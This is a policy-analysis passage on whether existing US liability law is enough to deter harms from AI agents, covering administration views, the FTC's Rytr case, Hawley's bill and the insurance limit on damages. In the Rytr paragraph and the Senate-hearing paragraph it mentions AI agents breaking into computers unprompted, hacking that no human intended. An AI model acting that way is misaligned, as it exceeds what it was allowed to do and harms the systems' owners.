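### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reported. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules. The case for this view is that a company that must pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, while a regulator might require precautions that soon become outdated.

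That is a good argument for liability, but it doesn't show that current law imposes it. Under negligence law, a careful creator is not liable for what its software does, and the victim of a financial loss may have no claim even against a careless creator. Bessent's statement describes Trahan's draft better than current law. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who pays.

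The Federal Trade Commission has taken a narrower view of toolmakers' liability. In 2024 it accused Rytr of selling an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chairman the following January, dissented. He thought a tool should not be treated as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud, and warned that doing so could turn honest innovators into lawbreakers. The commission set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Ferguson's objection is reasonable where a customer chooses to commit the fraud, but it is less persuasive where an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone asking it to, because there is no dishonest customer to blame.

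Some members of both parties criticize relying on existing law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with the White House and much of his own party. According to 葉, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said at the Senate hearing Hawley led on September 30 that it is hard to hold anyone responsible under current law for what AI agents do, especially for hacking that no human intended. Hawley's bill rests on the administration's premise that liability makes companies careful, but it would change the law to increase that liability.

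Every proposal that relies on damages is also limited by what the company can pay. The threat of liability stops growing once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets and insurance, so a developer worth $10 billion has little more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $10 billion one. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This limit hardly weakens the case for damages when a guest is scalded or an order of sheets is canceled, but it is a strong argument against relying on lawsuits instead of safety rules to prevent the worst accidents.
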